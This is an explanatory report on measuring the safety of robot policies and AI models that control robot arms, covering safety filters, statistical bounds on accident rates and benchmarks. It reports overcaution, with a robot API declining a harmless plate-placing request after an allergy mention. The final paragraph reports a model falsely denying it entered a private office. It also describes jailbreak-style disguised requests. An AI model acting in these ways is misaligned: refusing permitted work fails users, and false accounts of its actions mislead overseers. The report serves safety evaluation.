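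RL training needs accurate records of what the filter did. Suppose the policy steers towards the kettle, the filter prevents the collision and the trial earns the full reward. If training credits that reward to the policy's original command, the policy learns that steering towards the kettle is fine, and may be more dangerous when the filter fails. Training should therefore use the command the robot actually carried out, and could also penalise the policy in proportion to the size of each correction.

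Chunks that a check rejects are less reliable as training data because the robot never ran them. At the error rates in Pre-VLA's test, 28% of the chunks it rejects would be rejected by mistake, and a policy trained to avoid every rejected chunk would learn to avoid those too. Running the rejected chunks in a simulator first would show which ones were bad.

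## How would anyone know that a policy has become safe?

Researchers usually test a robot policy in a few dozen to a few hundred trials and report the share that succeeded. That many trials is enough to tell a good policy from a poor one, but gives very little information about an accident that happens once in 1,000 or 10,000 deliveries.

### What the usual scores leave out

In a success rate, a timeout and a smashed glass each count as one failure, and a delivery that scrapes past the kettle counts as a success.

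Throughput, the number of successes per hour, can be higher for a policy that fails more often. Suppose a careful policy takes 100 seconds per delivery and succeeds 98% of the time, while a hasty one takes 80 seconds and succeeds 90% of the time. The careful policy makes 36 attempts an hour and completes about 35. The hasty one makes 45 and completes about 40, so it has the higher throughput, even though it fails 4.5 times an hour, compared with 0.7 for the careful one.

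A safety cost counts harm directly but, as with the five hazards in Safety-CHORES, only the kinds of harm on its list.

A low rate of harm can also mean that the robot can't do much. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight VLAs in 91 simulated household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave with a cat in the door's path. π0.5 caused harm in 19.0% of trials. After further training on similar tasks without hazards, it caused harm in 34.6%. The policy had become better at tasks like closing doors, but its training hadn't taught it when not to do them.

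For this reason, Chang and colleagues also included 12 harmless scenes with the same kinds of task. There is some reason to call a policy safe if it does well in these scenes and rarely causes harm in the others.

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the Dream API, a commercial service for controlling two-armed robots, was extremely cautious. It caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but completed the task safely in only 28% of them. In one run, after the user mentioned a peanut allergy, the robot failed to carry out a harmless request to place a plate.

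### How many accident-free trials are enough?

The flower-arranging policy in the 96-robot study failed once in 120 trials, a success rate of 99.2%. The 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.02% to 4.6%, so the true rate could be as high as one in 22. The policy had failed twice in 120 trials before practice with the fleet, and a difference of one failure is too small to show improvement.

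A perfect record has limits too. If a policy has an accident with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest accident rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is approximately:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a policy completes n trials without an accident, statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on its accident rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The last column below assumes four minutes per trial, including the reset.

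| Trials without an accident | 95% upper bound on the accident rate | Time for one robot working nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 52 minutes |
| 120 | 2.5% | 8 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 83 days |

The first row corresponds to a real result from Zhu and colleagues, who tested five general-purpose models controlling a physical arm, with and without a safety layer that reviews tasks and movements against the camera images. With the layer, four of the models caused no harm in 13 runs each. Without it, the same four caused harm in 12 of 52 runs. This is strong evidence that the layer reduces harm, but much weaker evidence that any of the four systems is safe. A system that causes harm in one run out of five would complete 13 runs without causing any about 5% of the time.

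Repeating a scene also adds less evidence than testing a new one. With the layer, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs, which covered 92 tasks three times each. If every run counts as independent, the upper bound on the rate of harm is about 1.1%. If the outcome depends mostly on the task, 92 is the more realistic value of *n*, and the bound is about 3.2%.

It takes about 30,000 trials without an accident to show that a policy has fewer than one accident in 10,000 trials. At the pace of the 96-robot fleet, that would take about 21 hours. If one accident happens, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. The count also has to start again after every update, since the new version may fail in new ways.

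Even that standard may be too low for a popular product. If 100,000 households each had a robot that fetched two mugs a day, one accident in 10,000 deliveries would mean about 7,300 accidents a year.

Someone or something also has to notice the accidents. If a model that reviews the recordings catches only 80% of the accidents, a clean record has to be a quarter longer, or about 37,500 trials, to support the same conclusion. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planning model that looks for spills and slips in raw video, which could take over some of this work. But it still makes many mistakes in following events on video, and was right only 57.4% of the time when it had to sort moments in a task into five levels of progress.

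### Instructions that no robot could carry out

Some benchmarks test directly for faults that don't show up in success rates. *VLA-RISK*, submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, describes a benchmark of impossible instructions. The researchers had GPT-5 change at most about a tenth of the text of ordinary instructions, then gave the new instructions to policies that had succeeded with the old ones. The table shows the results for OpenVLA on simulated tabletop tasks.

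| What is wrong with the instruction | Example | Normal success | Success after the change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory attributes | A "red blue cup" | 72.5% | 55.0% | 76% |
| Impossible action | Move the drawer upward | 57.5% | 46.5% | 81% |
| Inconsistent positions | Put the block both left and right | 82.0% | 71.0% | 87% |

No robot can complete an impossible task, so a success after the change must mean that it completed the original one. The ratio in the last column is the benchmark's main score, and the researchers report that it averages 64% over all the tests of impossible instructions. Those tests include π0 choosing between paintings and a driving model predicting a car's path. Two of the twelve ratios behind the average don't match the success rates published beside them, and recalculating those two brings the average to about 61%.

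These results show that the policies often carried on as though the instruction made sense. They measure restraint less well, because the ratio also falls when the robot tries and fails. The researchers kept the changes that fooled the policies most often, so the ratios describe selected hard cases.

None of the tests involved a physical robot, and the ratio doesn't measure harm. For example, picking up the red cup may be a sensible response to "red blue cup".

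### From written answers to moving arms

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks mostly test the model that plans, not the policy that moves the arm. The original version graded written answers to questions based on hospital injury reports, according to Chang and colleagues. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds images and videos of safe situations turning dangerous and tests whether a model respects physical constraints.

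Google DeepMind released two more tests in 2026. Parada (2026) announced one of them, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It checks whether a planner that gives commands to a VLA refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner released at the same time, stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

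Recognising an event is only useful if the model does it in time. Hansen and Xu tested how accurately a planner could find the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its average error was 0.96 seconds, long enough for a moving arm to hit something.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out in November and contains hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The 99.5% score doesn't apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the VLA that Google DeepMind released on the same day.

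Gemini 4 Argon did much worse when it had to control a robot. Chang and colleagues ran twelve general-purpose models in the same 91 scenes as the VLAs. They first showed each model a picture and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. In a separate test, they gave the model the instruction and had it control a simulated arm through commands such as "pick" and "place".

| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused when controlling the arm | Caused harm |
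|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Qwen3-VL-235B caused little harm because it failed at almost every task. Most of the other models seemed far safer in their written answers than they were in practice. GPT-6 Astra's written answer identified closing the microwave near the cat as risky. When the model controlled the arm, its plan was to keep clear of the cat, but the arm hit the cat.

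In about half of the harmful trials, the model's written comments never mentioned the hazard or whoever was in danger. The models did worst with poisons, refusing only 6.7% of the time when told to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food or within reach of a baby or a kitten.

The scene affected the rate of harm more than the wording of the request did. When Chang and colleagues rewrote the instructions with methods from jailbreak research, such as adding an everyday reason, the rate barely changed. Harm was most common, at 49.7%, when the original request sounded ordinary and only the image showed the danger. A test of disguised requests, such as ASIMOV-Jailbreak, may therefore miss much of the risk in a home, where people will mostly ask for ordinary things.

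This benchmark has gaps too. Its simulator doesn't model heat or breakage, so "harm" means objects ending up in a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. None of the tasks can be completed safely, so the tests can't show whether a robot would find a safe alternative when one exists, such as a path around the kettle.

Models controlling physical robot arms also rarely gave explicit refusals. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 controlled real two-armed robots. In 300 trials of five hazardous tasks, the models explicitly refused 22 times. Twenty of those refusals came from one model on one task, so a refusal on one dangerous task was a poor guide to whether a model would refuse the others.

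### Do test results hold in a real room?

Zhu and colleagues tested the same models in simulation and on a physical arm. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, includes tasks that the robot can finish safely if it plans well, such as moving a cup to a coaster with a laptop in between. They count near misses as harm, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand. The table shows how often three models caused harm without the safety layer.

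| Model | Simulation (276 runs) | Physical arm (13 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 38% |

All three did worse on the physical arm, but this comparison can't establish by how much. The 15% figure is only two of 13 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 45%, and the two sets of tasks differed.

The difference was clearer when people were present. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined to work near a person. Two of the tasks on the physical arm were to move a cleaver around a hand and to pass a small knife to someone. Neither model completed either task safely, nor did Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Many of the runs never reached the required movement.

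With the safety layer, each of the four models succeeded safely in 11 of its 13 runs, and its other two runs were on these two tasks. The models' record of zero harm therefore includes no run in which they completed either task.

The models may do less harm when they treat a scene as real. Chang and colleagues told every model that the images showed a real home, because otherwise the models often called the baby a doll. Adding a reminder that the people and animals were living beings lowered the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. If this explains part of the gap, a simulated test could overstate both how often a model would harm people in a real kitchen and how useful it would be there.

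Safety on one benchmark doesn't guarantee safety on another. A version of π0.5 that had been given LIBERO-Safety's safety training caused harm in 20.9% of Chang and colleagues' trials, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary version. The training dealt largely with avoiding collisions, which doesn't teach a policy to keep medicine away from a baby. The training may also have made the policy more capable, which would raise its rate of harm in these scenes.

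Changes in appearance matter as well. SafeVLA's safety cost rose above its limit when the colours, lighting and materials changed together.

These gaps limit what the 3/*n* rule can show, because the bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. The accident rate in use is an average over all the conditions the robot meets:

accident rate = Σ (share of deliveries in a condition × accident rate in that condition)

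Suppose a robot completes 30,000 deliveries in an empty kitchen without an accident. At home, a toddler is near the counter in 1% of deliveries, and the robot has an accident in 5% of those. These accidents alone occur at a rate of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000 deliveries, which is five times the test's upper bound of one in 10,000.

The same formula can reduce the number of trials needed. If researchers ran 300 trials with a moving child-sized dummy and had no accidents, the accident rate in that condition would probably be below 1%. Multiplying that rate by the 1% of deliveries with a toddler nearby gives at most one such accident in 10,000 deliveries. This estimate depends on the dummy behaving like a child and on toddlers being nearby in only 1% of deliveries, and it covers only this danger.

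### What is known about robots in use?

Companies have published very little about how often VLA-driven robots cause accidents outside the laboratory. One of the few deployment figures comes from Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz, which tested a humanoid robot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the work, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

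As 凤凰网科技 points out, the company didn't disclose the number of trials, how long each task took or the pace of the line. Without the number of trials, the 96% success rate is hard to interpret. If it means 24 out of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to nearly 100%. If it means 960 out of 1,000, the interval is about 95% to 97%. In either case, we still wouldn't know whether the failures were dropped brackets or collisions with workers.

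The pilot's success rate also doesn't carry over to other jobs. In Google DeepMind's own tests, the same VLA closed a toolbox lid in 93% of trials, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, as 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

Google DeepMind's model card for its planner, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits developers from using it for safety-critical purposes, including in settings where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause "death, personal injury, or property damage". A kitchen with a toddler and a boiling kettle could fit that description.

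Published accounts of accidents come mainly from laboratories, and many involve general-purpose models rather than VLAs. In Zhu and colleagues' physical trials, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 drove the arm into the tabletop, and Grok 4.7 also hit the camera on the robot's wrist. The researchers removed GPT-6 Luna from the physical tests to protect the robot and its operators. They also cite earlier tests in which GPT-6 Astra damaged hardware.

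The lack of published accident reports from homes and factories isn't evidence that there have been no accidents. For anyone to estimate an accident rate, companies would have to publish both the number of accidents and the number of tasks attempted, because ten spills in 1,000 deliveries are far worse than ten in a million. They would also need to record which version of the policy was running, how often a person stepped in, and near misses, which are more common than injuries and so reveal a problem sooner.

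These records should come from cameras and force sensors, because a robot's own account may be false. In 62 of 100 simulated runs by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.
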